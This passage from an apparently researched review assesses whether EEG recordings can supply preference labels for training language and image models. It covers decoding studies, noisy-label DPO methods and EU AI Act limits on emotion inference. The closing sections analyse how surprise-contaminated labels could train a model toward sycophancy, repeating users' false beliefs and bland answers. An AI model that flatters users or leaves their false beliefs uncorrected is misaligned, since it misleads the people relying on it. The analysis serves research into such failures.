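| Agreement and disagreement with moral statements | 52% | 52% | 1 of 13 |

Chance accuracy was about 50% in every comparison. The cross-validation in the last column used only the training trials. When each person has a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one of 13 will pass by chance about half the time, so the result for agreement is what guessing would produce.

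### What the 76% and the 62% could mean

The highest figure, 76%, is the weakest evidence about morality because the "moral" and "neutral" words also differed in other ways. The moral words ended statements, while the neutral ones, such as "should", "generally" and "about", came from the middle. The moral words followed a cross, while most neutral words followed another word. The moral words also completed the meaning of the sentence, determined which response readers should give and carried more emotion. A decoder could reach 76% by detecting any of these differences. Gherman and Zander acknowledge the differences in position, meaning and emotion, and describe the result as a broad response to morally charged words.

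Their factual task could have provided a better comparison, because its final words also followed a cross, completed a sentence and required a decision, but most had no moral content. If a decoder trained on moral and neutral words labeled final words such as "sweet" and "puppy" as moral, it would be detecting the end of a statement.

The 62% result for true and false statements has fewer problems, since the true and false words appeared in the same position. But the facts were so obvious that the true endings were also the expected ones. For example, "puppy" is both false and surprising after "A baby cat is called a". The experiment didn't include surprising truths or expected falsehoods, as a crossed design would, so it can't separate the effect of falsity from that of surprise.

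The false statements did not evoke the usual larger N400. Gherman and Zander suggest this is because no participant was a native English speaker, and people predict words less well in a second language. Overlap with an early positivity, as in Meng and colleagues' experiment, could also have hidden an N400. The false endings did evoke a broad positivity after 500 ms, which Gherman and Zander identify as a P600. Whichever explanation for the missing N400 is right, the decoder may have relied on a response to reconsidering or classifying the sentence, which someone reading for pleasure might not do.

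The button press could also have affected the results. The right arrow always meant "incorrect", so a decoder might have detected preparation for a particular movement. The moral task used the same keys and hand, and decoding failed there, which weakens this explanation, but participants may have chosen a key sooner in the easier factual task. The larger problem is that participants had to judge every statement, and nobody has shown that the 62% result would hold for people who are simply reading.

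An accuracy of 62% would be low for practical use even if it held. If 5% of a model's statements were false, and the decoder were equally accurate on true and false ones, only about 8% of the statements it flagged would be false.

Both researchers worked for Zander Laboratories, a company that shares Zander's name, and their paper cites a patent by Zander and colleagues on the technology. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the paper's description of the results as promising, but not to doubt the reported failure to decode agreement, because that result was less convenient for the company.

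### What a failure with 13 people can show

Across the 13 people, held-out accuracy for agreement had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The standard error of the average is 9/√13, or 2.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 57%. Gherman and Zander's result therefore makes an average accuracy of 60% or more unlikely for this kind of decoder in this task, but does not rule out 54%.

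The spread in accuracy between people also doesn't suggest that the method worked for a few of them. Each person had about 29 held-out trials, and guessing alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on that many trials.

Faulty recordings are unlikely to explain the failure, because the same type of decoder, used with the same people and equipment, could distinguish true statements from false ones in the factual task. According to Gherman and Zander, Andreessen had a similar result earlier, in 2023, when single-trial decoders trained on recordings from experiments by Van Berkum and colleagues and by Leuthold and colleagues did not significantly exceed chance accuracy in either case.

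A failure with one set of features still does not show that the information is missing from the EEG. Averaging the voltage in 50 ms steps works well for responses that start at a fixed delay, but it can miss a change in the strength of a rhythm whose peaks fall at different times on each trial. *Covert Intention to Answer "Yes" or "No" Can Be Decoded* reports decoding, from single trials, whether people intended to answer "yes" or "no" to questions about themselves. The same researchers had earlier found that the two intentions differ mainly in alpha rhythms, at roughly 8 to 12 cycles per second. Intending to say "yes" is not the same as agreeing with a text, since a person can truthfully answer "no" to "Is your name John?" without objecting to anything. But the result is a reason to test rhythms before concluding that EEG cannot separate agreement from disagreement.

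The 13 participants also held similar views, and every statement concerned a subject they were likely to feel strongly about. This should have made disagreement easier to detect, but the statements they agreed with may have been almost as arousing as those they rejected. If decoders usually depend on differences in arousal, they would have had little to use here. That would explain why moral words could be distinguished from neutral ones while agreement could not be distinguished from disagreement, but Gherman and Zander did not collect the arousal ratings for individual statements needed to test this.

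The experiments are consistent with a weak signal that Hundrieser and colleagues could detect with nearly 60 people and that Gherman and Zander could have missed with 13. A larger study could settle whether accuracy is 50% or 54%, but either would be too low to label a single statement usefully.

### Answers with no single onset

In every experiment described so far, the computer received the exact time at which the important word appeared. Gherman and Zander's participants saw a four-letter word for 860 ms. At that rate, a 300-word answer would take more than four minutes to read, compared with 75 seconds for someone reading freely at four words per second.

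To study free reading, researchers can use an eye tracker and measure the EEG from the moment the eyes settle on each word, which gives a fixation-related potential. For example, researchers have recorded eye movements and EEG together while 47 people read 22 articles in Chinese, a total of 2,504 words. The difficulty is that the eyes move on before the brain has finished responding. If fixation k begins at time τ_k and evokes the response s_k, the electrode records

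x(t) = Σ s_k(t − τ_k) + n(t)

where n is noise. Suppose a reader looks at three words in turn, starting at 0, 250 and 500 ms. At 400 ms, the recording combines the N400 to the first word with the visual response to the second, which is then 150 ms old. At 600 ms, it combines the first word's late positivity, the second word's N400 and the third word's visual response. A single voltage can't reveal how much each word contributed.

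Researchers can use regression to separate the overlapping responses to successive words because the gaps between fixations vary. If the second word follows the first by 200 ms on some occasions and 300 ms on others, its response overlaps different parts of the first word's response, and thousands of fixations provide enough data to estimate both. The method assumes that words of the same type evoke the same response, so it estimates an average response to, say, unpredictable words. It can subtract the typical response to a neighbouring word from a single trial, but it can't remove whatever was unusual about the response to that neighbour on that occasion.

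Overlap can also create a false sign of disagreement. Suppose readers spend 350 ms on words they doubt and 250 ms on others. The visual response to the next word then arrives 100 ms later, so the voltage after a doubted word differs even if doubt has no direct effect on the EEG. A decoder that learned this difference would only be measuring how long the eyes stayed on the word, which the eye tracker already records.

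Reading causes other complications. People start processing the next word before they look at it, and each eye movement produces its own voltage. Readers also don't always notice a problem at the word that reveals it. In a recipe, "add the eggs" seems fine until the reader remembers that the question asked for a vegan cake.

Measuring EEG rhythms over a whole sentence or paragraph avoids the need for an exact onset, but makes it harder to tell what the person was reacting to. The strength of a rhythm can also change with effort or drowsiness, not only with opinion.

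### From many reactions to one label

A decoder that scored each sentence separately would still have to combine the scores into a label for the answer. Suppose it correctly classifies about 62% of both true and false sentences. In a 20-sentence answer, it would flag an average of 7.6 sentences as false if all were true, and 7.84 if one were false. Each count would have a standard deviation of about 2.2, so choosing the answer with fewer flags would pick the correct one only about 53% of the time. Rejecting every answer with a flag would be useless, because a correct answer would get no flags only about once in 14,000 readings.

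These calculations treat the decoder's mistakes as independent. A tired reader or a loose electrode would affect many sentences at once, so the real counts would probably vary more.

A better decoder would still need a rule for weighting each reaction. One wrong dose can outweigh 19 helpful sentences about a medicine, while a wrong date in an anecdote may not matter. An answer may also repeat a common myth to refute it. Readers who reject the myth will disagree with the sentence stating it but agree with the answer, and a decoder that counts negative reactions would penalize the answer for that sentence.

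Researchers could try to learn such a rule from ratings of whole answers. But the meaning of a reaction depends on the surrounding text, so the rule would need the text as well as the EEG, and it might then predict the ratings from the text alone.

Another approach is to wait until the reader has finished, show a question such as "Did this help?", and decode the EEG response to the question. The question has a clear onset, and by then the reader has weighed the good and bad parts of the answer. But this approach would give up the sentence-by-sentence detail that makes EEG attractive, and most readers could press a button just as easily. For readers who can't, decoding a yes-or-no response after the answer may be more realistic than decoding their reactions as they read.

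## What has EEG added to the training or steering of generative models?

Gherman and Zander's decoder could not classify whether readers agreed with individual sentences, even on subjects they cared about. Three recent projects have reported that EEG contains information about people's preferences, and one of them used that information to train a language model. These results are compatible because the three projects used different labels, and some of their systems also used information other than EEG.

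### Sentiment labels from movie reviews

Harada and Oseki took their recordings from the Zurich Cognitive Language Processing Corpus (ZuCo), a public collection of EEG and eye-tracking data. Its 12 readers had to judge whether each movie-review sentence was positive, neutral or negative. The correct answers came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which predates the EEG recordings and labels 140 of the sentences positive, 137 neutral and 123 negative. Harada and Oseki used these labels to pair positive sentences with neutral and negative ones, and marked the positive sentence as "chosen" in every pair.

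Harada and Oseki tested two versions of the same language model as decoders. The table shows how often each gave the positive sentence the higher score, for sentences left out of its training. Guessing would give 50%.

| Decoder's input | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |

EEG added 3.6 percentage points in one version and 2.5 in the other. Harada and Oseki argue that the features must contain relevant information, because random numbers made the decoder worse. But random numbers are a weak control, because useless inputs can harm any decoder trained on a few hundred sentences. Random numbers also lack everything that links a real recording to its sentence, including links unrelated to sentiment.

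Reading time is one such link, because the EEG for each word covers only the time the reader's eyes stayed on it. A longer gaze provides more EEG, which makes the word's features less noisy, so the features can reflect how long the reader looked even if the brain activity had nothing to do with sentiment. Harada and Oseki did not test a decoder that received the text and gaze durations without the EEG, or repeat the test with recordings swapped between sentences.

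If the gain did come from brain activity, it may be because the readers were trying to classify each sentence and their EEG reflected their conclusion about the reviewer's opinion of the film. Decoding that conclusion would be an achievement, but it would not show what the readers thought of the review.

The gain is also less certain than it would be with 3,640 independent test pairs, because many pairs share a sentence. In each of ten rounds, the researchers held out about 40 sentences, 14 of them positive, and compared every positive sentence with each of the other 26. A gain of 3.6 points is about 131 pairs, and moving just five positive sentences from below the 26 others in their round to above them would change 130.

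The study did not measure an ERN or a reward positivity, and the EEG for each word usually ended just as a reward positivity would begin.

### Training on the decoded labels

Harada and Oseki then used DPO to train GPT-2-large, a small language model by current standards, to write more positive movie reviews. They trained one copy on labels decoded from text and EEG, one on labels decoded from text alone, and one on human ratings. GPT-4o judged which copy's reviews were more positive. The copy trained with EEG did about as well as the others, or slightly better.

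Only 47 of the 400 sentences had human ratings, so the researchers limited this comparison to 506 pairs made from those sentences. If the decoder was as accurate on these pairs as on the rest, EEG increased the number of correct labels by only about 18, a change unlikely to have a visible effect on the trained model. The copy trained without EEG also performed about as well as the one trained on human ratings, so the result is what one would expect if EEG had added nothing.

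The human ratings also measured sentiment, and GPT-4o was asked to pick the more positive review. The experiment did not measure whether a person preferred one text to another.

The paper reports 47 sentences, but its counts of 22 positive, 6 neutral and 17 negative add up to 45. The 506 pairs match the number of ways to pair the 22 positive sentences with the 23 others. But a held-out group contained only about 14 positive sentences, so some pairs must combine sentences from different groups, which were scored by separately trained decoders. Those scores are not directly comparable, because the Bradley-Terry penalty constrains only the differences between scores from the same decoder. The paper does not explain how the researchers handled this.

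The model's output became steadily more positive as Harada and Oseki trained it on more pairs, even when the prompt was negative. One prompt came from a review whose writer asked whether anyone needed a 77-minute film to make an obvious point. The trained model's response was "Absolutely!", followed by praise for the performances. The study's measure counts this as a success because every correct label favoured the positive sentence.

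### Satisfaction with generated images

Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring preference, because their labels recorded whether each participant was satisfied with an image. Their best decoder, a large neural network pretrained on other people's EEG, was right 80.7% of the time, with chance at 50%. Its accuracy was above chance for all ten participants, and with up to 100 trials from each, luck is not a plausible explanation.

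The way the researchers divided the trials could still have inflated the figure. The paper mentions folds, which implies cross-validation, but does not state whether each person had a separate decoder. If everyone shared one, the same image could appear in training with one person's rating and in testing with another's. The decoder could then recognize the brain's response to that image and predict the rating it usually received. Slow changes in the recording are less of a concern because the images came in random order.

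Even with a clean division, the two groups of images would differ in more than satisfaction. Many prompts were deliberately difficult, such as one asking for seven ice cubes and three coins. A participant who reads that prompt for five seconds and then sees six ice cubes will be dissatisfied and will also notice a mismatch. Researchers could show the same image after two prompts, one for six ice cubes and one for seven, to rule out an effect of the picture. They could also tell participants before each image whether a good or a poor generator had made it, so that some failures would be expected and dissatisfaction could be separated from surprise.

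The time window may also have helped the decoder, because the researchers timed it backward from the button press. Suppose a rating screen replaces the image after three seconds, and a participant then takes 0.5 seconds to press "Satisfied" but 1.5 seconds to press "Unsatisfied". The screen would appear 0.2 seconds before the window ends on satisfied trials and 1.2 seconds before it ends on unsatisfied ones. A decoder could tell the trials apart by the timing of the visual response to the screen. The paper reports no response times, so readers cannot check this.

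Zhang and colleagues tested whether the hand movement explained their result. Accuracy was highest, at 80.4%, for the EEG from two seconds to one second before the press, and it fell as the press approached. Removing the electrodes over the movement areas affected accuracy least. Both findings are evidence against movement as the main source, but neither rules out a difference in response times as an explanation.

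Eye and muscle signals are harder to rule out as a source of the decoder's accuracy. Accuracy fell most, to 75.9%, when the researchers removed the electrodes at the front of the head, where these signals are strong. The paper describes filtering the recordings but doesn't describe a procedure for removing eye or muscle activity. The researchers also recorded four channels of eye movement but discarded them. Training a second decoder on those channels alone would have shown how much of the accuracy eye movements could explain.

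The result does not depend on an ERN or a reward positivity. A simpler classifier reached 77.9% accuracy using only rhythms from 8 to 45 Hz, a range that excludes most of the slow voltage changes that make up both responses. Whatever it detected was enough to nearly match the best decoder.

Emotional engagement could be part of it, but it is a poor guide to liking. *The Study of Human Preference Based on Integrated Analysis* (2025) recorded people's responses to pictures of things such as hats, snacks and pets. The late positive potential was larger for both preferred and non-preferred items. At the front of the head, the N1, an earlier response associated with visual attention, was larger for preferred items, so attention may have differed before people made any considered judgment.

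### Did the EEG improve the images?

Zhang and colleagues next tried to steer seven image generators. When the decoder's output was "unsatisfied", a vision-language model compared the image with the original request and rewrote the prompt. The generator then ran again, up to five times. Five people rated the first and final images. The table shows the results for four of the generators.

| Image generator | Satisfied with first image | Satisfied with final image | Average rating out of 5, first and final |
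|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3.3% | 27.6% | 2.56, 3.08 |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39.0% | 80.5% | 3.31, 4.01 |
| GPT-4o Image | 64.8% | 92.4% | 3.67, 4.16 |
| Doubao-seedream-4-0 | 58.1% | 95.2% | 4.13, 4.23 |

The EEG supplied only a decision to stop or try again. The rewriting model identified what was wrong using only the image and the prompts. The improvement in the table combines both contributions, and neither the paper nor its appendix includes a control that would separate them. As controls, the researchers could have rewritten every prompt five times, stopped at random, or let the rewriting model decide when the image was good enough.

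The control matters because the published results are compatible with the improvement coming almost entirely from the EEG or entirely from rewriting. For a rough calculation, suppose that rewriting never helps, so every attempt by GPT-4o Image has a 64.8% chance of satisfying the user, and that the decoder correctly classifies 80% of good images and 80% of bad ones. On each attempt, the chance of accepting a good image is 0.648 × 0.8 = 0.52, and the chance of accepting a bad one is 0.352 × 0.2 = 0.07. About 88% of accepted images would then be good, which is close to the reported 92%, and nearly all the improvement would come from the EEG. But if rewriting alone raises the figure to 92%, a system without EEG would do just as well.

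Rewriting probably accounts for much of the improvement with Stable Diffusion XL, where reported satisfaction rose from 3.3% to 28%. If rewriting had not helped, a decoder with 80% accuracy would have raised satisfaction to only about 10%. Even a perfect decoder would have raised it to only about 18%, the chance that at least one of six attempts succeeds.

GPT-4o's image scores rose steadily over five rounds instead of varying at random. Zhang and colleagues argue that the EEG must therefore be guiding the improvement, but a rewriting model that corrects one or two more defects each round would produce the same rise.

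Two other results need an explanation. For Doubao-seedream-4-0, the share of satisfied judgments rose by 37 percentage points but the average rating rose by only 0.10 points out of 5, even though the same five people provided both. The appendix gives success rates of about 70% to 75% for the strongest commercial generators on the difficult prompts, but these match neither the rates for the first images nor those for the final ones.

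The missing control matters to the system's intended users because, if five automatic rewrites work as well as EEG, a person with ALS could get the better image without wearing a cap. EEG would be more useful for questions of taste, such as whether a portrait looks too gloomy, which a rewriting model cannot infer from the prompt.

### Choosing between two answers

*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* is the only one of the three projects that recorded EEG while people made the kind of comparison RLHF and DPO use. They compared answers from models that process both images and text. Real EEG predicted their preferences better than noise did, but adding it to existing reward models did not improve those models' performance.

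The EEG fitted the human preference labels better than labels generated by an AI model. This is mildly encouraging, because a signal that depended only on a property of the text, such as its length, might fit both sets of labels about equally well. But someone comparing two answers may also look longer at one of them and prepare to select it, and both could affect the EEG. The abstract mentions only "EEG features", not an ERN or a reward positivity.

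A weak signal can contain information and still fail to improve a reward model. Suppose EEG alone identifies the preferred answer 55% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the reward model's. The EEG signal multiplies or divides the odds by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. If the reward model gives answer A a 60% chance of being preferred, EEG can raise this to 65% or lower it to 55%, but A remains the better guess either way. EEG can change the label only when the reward model's estimate is between 45% and 55%.

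This suggests using EEG only for pairs that the reward model scores almost equally. EEG might also help with people whose tastes are unusual, since a reward model trained on many raters mostly predicts a typical rater's preferences. Both uses need direct testing, because closely scored pairs may also evoke weak or mixed reactions in people.

### Gaze, mouse movements and relevance

Research on eye movements gives another reason to be cautious about Harada and Oseki's 3.6 points. They combined text and EEG using a method from *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024), which added gaze information to reward models and reported accuracy gains of more than 10% on existing preference datasets. That study used software to predict gaze from the text alone, including how long readers would spend on each word and how often they would return to it, and did not track anyone's eyes.

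The gain therefore cannot have come from anyone's reaction to a particular answer. The software had learned from real readers which words tend to hold their attention, and this knowledge may have helped the reward model. EEG features could help in the same way, by indicating which words are hard to read, even if they contain no information about the reader's opinion.

Chang and colleagues recorded real behavior and found which parts of it were useful. They trained eight small language models with DPO on predicted preferences, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10. The mouse and gaze predictors in the table also used simple text features such as answer length.

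| Source of the labels | Accuracy in predicting the user's preference | Improvement in answers after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | 55% | 0.12 points |
| Gaze | 61% | 0.11 points |
| Mouse | 63% | 0.35 points |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 points |
| Users' stated preferences | Not applicable | 0.11 points |

A model trained on mouse movements alone was almost as accurate as one trained on both mouse and gaze, and it led to more improvement in training. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model trained on both had picked up noise in the webcam's estimates of gaze. Mouse movements are informative partly because people have to scroll to finish a long answer, and they tend to read further and longer when they like it.

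Predicted labels that were right 63% of the time led to more improvement than the users' own stated preferences. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the predicted labels' confidence levels, which the stated preferences lacked and which let training give more weight to the clearest cases. A better model after training is therefore weak evidence that its labels measure preference more accurately. The same caution applies to Harada and Oseki's finding that EEG labels worked about as well as human ones.

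Search engine researchers have tried to use EEG to estimate whether a result is relevant or satisfying. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 system by Ye and colleagues that models users' satisfaction with information systems. Relevance should be easier to decode than preference, because people usually know what they are looking for before they search. A relevant document is then like the target letter in an oddball task, and may evoke a P300 for the same reason.

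That advantage mostly disappears with a conversational model, because two competent answers to the same question are usually both relevant. A false answer can also be as relevant as a true one. If someone asks for the maximum dose of a medicine, a sentence that gives the wrong dose is still relevant to the question.

### Paid raters and the EU's ban on inferring emotions

A company that records EEG from paid raters as they read answers might break European Union law if its decoder is taken to infer their emotions. Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025 (Marassi, 2025, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*).

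Paid rating probably counts as taking place in a workplace, a term that the law firm Freshfields describes as covering any setting where a person works. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, but the Act defines such data to include physiological characteristics, which should cover EEG. The guidelines also cite an article on brain scanning at work when they list uses of emotion recognition.

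The harder issue is whether a preference label reveals an emotion. The table applies the guidelines to the things an EEG decoder might measure.

| What the decoder is taken to measure | Likely position under the ban |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Covered, because the Act lists it as an example of an emotion |
| Surprise | Covered, for the same reason |
| Which answer the rater is about to choose | Possibly covered, because the Commission includes intentions |
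| Agreement | Unclear, because the Act does not list it, but the Commission reads "emotions" widely |
| Fatigue | Not covered, because the Act treats it as a physical state |
| Whether a sentence is positive | Probably not covered if the label describes only the text |

Zhang and colleagues' decoder would be the hardest to defend if a company used it on paid raters, because its output is "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". Harada and Oseki's labels describe movie reviews, so a company could argue that their decoder infers nothing about the reader's feelings. That argument would be weaker if the company also presented the labels as the reader's own preferences.

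Renaming the output may not be enough to avoid the ban. The European Commission warns against circumventing it by referring to attitudes instead of emotions. A footnote suggests that, when a company places a system on the market, the ban can apply if the technology is capable of inferring emotions. A decoder sold as an "error detector" could therefore still fall under the ban if it works by detecting surprise or annoyance.

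The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses that the Act prohibits emotion recognition only in certain settings. The ban does not apply to someone who wears a headset at home to give feedback to a chatbot, but the Act classes emotion-recognition systems it does not ban as high-risk and requires transparency about their use. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which would protect many university experiments but might not protect a company's routine labeling.

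The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states that each case needs its own assessment. A company could not rely on scientific doubt about the signal as a defence. If it argued that its decoder detects only surprise and not satisfaction, it would still be admitting that the decoder detects an emotion on the Act's list.

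## What does a model learn when the labels measure something else?

A decoder's mistakes can be random, meaning equally likely for any answer, or systematic, meaning they depend on some property of the answer. For example, a decoder makes systematic mistakes if it gives bad labels to surprising answers even when the reader agrees with them. A developer can make up for random mistakes by collecting more data, but more data doesn't correct systematic mistakes and only makes the wrong result look more certain.

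### Random mistakes

Suppose a decoder labels one of two answers as preferred and is wrong with probability e, whichever answer the reader prefers. If readers prefer answer A with probability p, the label "A" comes either from readers who prefer A and whom the decoder classifies correctly, or from readers who prefer B and whom it misclassifies:

P(label A) = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Random mistakes therefore move every preference closer to 50%. Gherman and Zander's decoder had an error rate of 38% with true and false statements (e = 0.38). For a pair where 90% of readers prefer A, a decoder with that error rate would output "A" only about 60% of the time (0.38 + 0.24 × 0.9), and even if everyone preferred A, it would do so only 62% of the time.

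Information theory puts a price on this. A perfect label for an evenly matched pair carries one bit of information. A label with error rate e carries

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits, which is 0.04 for e = 0.38. About 24 such labels carry as much information as one perfect label.

If the mistakes were independent, repeated readings of the same pair could recover the reader's preference. A majority of five readings would be right about 72% of the time, and a majority of 11 about 80%. Reaching 95% would take about 45 readings.

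### Second readings and second readers

One person can't supply 45 useful readings of the same sentence, because the ending no longer surprises them the second time. "Socks" is a strange ending for "I like my coffee with cream and", but readers probably expect it more when they read the sentence again, as Chow, Lago and colleagues (2014) point out in *Additive Effects of Repetition and Predictability during Comprehension*. They describe an experiment in which people memorized sentence endings and then read the sentences again. The N400 shrank for endings that didn't fit but not for endings that did, so repetition reduced the difference a decoder would rely on.

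The change can be larger than the effects a decoder is meant to detect. In *Semantic Processing of Arabic Numbers Across Tasks*, the average voltage in the N400 period was 0.69 µV when a word first appeared and 1.65 µV when it appeared again. This difference is nearly twice the 0.50 µV effect that Van Berkum and colleagues found for words that clashed with a reader's values.

Repetition also affects comparisons between two answers. Chow and colleagues had 24 students memorize single words and then read sentences containing some of them. The memorized words evoked a smaller N400, whether or not the sentence made them predictable. Two answers to the same question share much of their vocabulary, so the second one a person reads should evoke smaller N400s for a reason unrelated to its quality.

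The alternative is to collect one reading from each of many people. Wang and Jung (2011), in *A Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Improving Human Performance*, recorded 20 people as they prepared to reach left or right, following an on-screen cue. One person's EEG predicted the direction 66% of the time. A vote among five people was right 80% of the time, and a vote among all 20 was right 95%. If people's errors were independent, voting would be right about 78% and 93% of the time, so it worked as well as the theory predicts. According to the review *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation*, voting is often the best way to combine several people's EEG, especially if it uses the decoders' scores instead of their yes-or-no outputs.

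But everyone in that experiment had the same correct answer, while readers of a conversational model have different preferences. Suppose two thirds of readers prefer answer A. With e = 0.38, the decoder outputs "A" 54% of the time, and a vote among 45 readers identifies the majority's preference only about 70% of the time. Reaching 95% would take about 420 readers. The resulting label would also be wrong for the third of readers who prefer B.

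For ordinary ratings, ignoring individual tastes seems to make predictions only slightly worse. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people. Information about the individual improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the average rater improved them by 1.11 points. People differed consistently, especially in how much they cared about length, but most had only about six conversations in the data, too few to estimate their tastes well.

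Pooling also works less well if readers make the same mistakes. If the mistakes in any two readings have a correlation of ρ, then n readings are worth about

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 45 readings are worth about eight, and no number of readers is worth more than ten. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest one source of such correlations. Paid raters often work under the same conditions, so stress or inattention may shift many of their judgments in the same direction. They offer this as a hypothesis and have not tested it. If it is true of ratings, it is a greater concern for EEG, which changes directly with drowsiness and stress.

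### Training methods that allow for wrong labels

A reward model can average over thousands of similar answers, much as a robot can learn from many noisy judgments of its moves, so a developer doesn't need 45 readings of every answer. Researchers have also designed training methods that correct for random mistakes in the labels.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the DPO loss. If L is the ordinary loss for a labeled pair and L′ is the loss with the label reversed, their version is

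[(1 − e)L − eL′] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over random label flips, the corrected DPO loss equals the loss that correct labels would have given. In one experiment, GPT-2-large learned to write positive film reviews from preference pairs with 40% of the labels randomly reversed, and a separate model scored its reviews for positivity. Ordinary DPO reached an average score of 0.88, and the corrected version reached 0.99, the same as training on clean labels. This was an easy case because the experiment left out pairs in which the two reviews had nearly equal scores.

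At a label error rate of e, the correction requires roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much data as clean labels would. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 5% to 20% as the usual range of error rates for human labels. The correction needs about 2.8 times as much data at 20%, but about 17 times as much at 38%.

The developer also has to know e accurately, because when e is high, a small mistake in it greatly changes the estimated preference. Solving the earlier formula for the true preference gives p = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e). If the decoder outputs "A" 59.6% of the time and e is 0.38, then p is 90%. A developer who believed e was 0.35 would calculate 82%, and one who believed it was 0.40 would calculate 98%.

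Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, weight labels individually instead of assuming a single error rate. They train a model with ordinary DPO, reduce the weight of labels that the trained model strongly contradicts, and repeat. When they randomly reversed 30% of the labels used to train a small language model, a reward model scored the resulting model's answers higher than those of a model trained on clean labels in 55% of comparisons, compared with 35% for ordinary DPO.

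Even this method can't find every wrong label. Luo and colleagues prove that when a label is as likely to be reversed as not, any attempt to tell from that label alone whether it was reversed will fail with a probability of at least 1/(1 + e^|d|). Here d is the difference between the two answers' true scores, and e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The probability of failure is therefore at least 5% for a gap of 3 and at least 27% for a gap of 1. Competent models often produce two good answers with similar scores, so many wrong labels would go unnoticed.

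All these results are about labeling mistakes that are at least partly random. *ROPO* (2024) describes random, symmetric label flips as the field's standard assumption. A decoder that responds to surprise breaks this assumption, because its mistakes depend on what the answer contains.

### Systematic mistakes

Suppose a decoder scores each answer as the user's agreement minus their surprise, and the user holds a false belief. If one answer corrects the belief, and the user accepts the correction (agreement 1) but is very surprised by it (surprise 2), that answer scores −1. Another answer vaguely repeats the belief and evokes neither agreement nor surprise, so it scores 0. The second answer scores higher, although the user agrees more with the first.

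Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score based on agreement alone would favour the correction 73% of the time, but the contaminated score favours it 27% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the developer's estimate would be 27%, give or take about 4 points. With 10,000, the margin would shrink to less than half a point, but the estimate would not move towards 73% however much data the developer collected.

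Adjusting for random flips doesn't help either. If the decoder also makes random mistakes at a rate of 0.38, the correction wins about 44% of comparisons. The formula for p turns this back into 27%, which removes the effect of the random mistakes but restores the systematic one in full.

If the decoder subtracted less than half of the surprise, the correction would still get the higher score. A developer would therefore need to know how strongly surprise affects the score, as well as whether it does.

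Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random and systematic mistakes by training a language model on human preferences with up to 40% of the labels reversed, either at random or in a way that favoured shorter answers. They measured how often the model gave the higher score to the answer people had preferred. Dr. DPO is an existing method for noisy labels. GAPO, their own method, gives less weight to pairs whose ranking a small change to the model would undermine.

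| Training method | No reversed labels | 40% reversed at random | 40% reversed to favour short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 63.3% | 57.0% | 52.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 44.9% |
| GAPO | 66.8% | 59.8% | 52.0% |

Every method did worse when labels were reversed systematically than when the same number were reversed at random. Dr. DPO did better than ordinary DPO with random mistakes, but with systematic mistakes it fell below the 50% expected from guessing. A method that handles one kind of mistake can therefore make the effects of the other kind worse.

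Simulations by Luo and colleagues help explain why. They represented a preference as a direction in a space of features and tied the reversed labels to a feature unrelated to the true preference. Ordinary DPO learned a direction about 34 degrees away from the true one, and correcting for the overall error rate did not change this angle. Their method reduced it only to 32 degrees, compared with 9 degrees for training on correct labels. The method needs its first round of DPO to learn roughly the right direction. If that round learns to avoid surprise, it will contradict the labels that reward surprising but welcome answers, and the method may discount those labels.

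### How training enlarges the mistake

Training turns a small difference in scores into a large difference in behavior. In the ideal case, RLHF and DPO multiply the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(score/β), then rescale the results to add up to 1. A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. If the starting model writes the correction and the repetition equally often, and they score −1 and 0, the trained model writes the correction 27% of the time at β = 1, 12% at β = 0.5, and about 1 time in 22,000 at β = 0.1.

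*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this. Training makes a behavior more common exactly when answers with that behavior have a higher average value of e^(score/β) under the starting model than answers without it. The proof assumes unlimited preference data, so the effect does not come from having too few labels. The size of the change is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is how often the starting model shows the behavior, so if that model almost always corrects a particular false belief, training has little agreement with the belief to amplify.

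### Familiar, easy and bland answers

Harada and Oseki trained a language model on labels decoded partly from EEG, but they did not test the effects of penalizing surprise, effort or arousal. The predictions below are inferences from how preference training works.

A model trained to avoid surprising its readers would probably favour facts they already know. It might leave out an unlikely but serious diagnosis, or a research finding that contradicts common sense. Since labels based on a small N400 tend to favour text to which the model already assigns a high probability, repeated training could also make its answers more alike.

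The way a developer combines the responses to individual words would create further side effects. Summing them favours short answers because every word adds to the total, while averaging them favours padding. If a 100-word answer has an average surprisal of 4 bits per word, adding 100 words of predictable filler at 1 bit each reduces the average to 2.5 bits.

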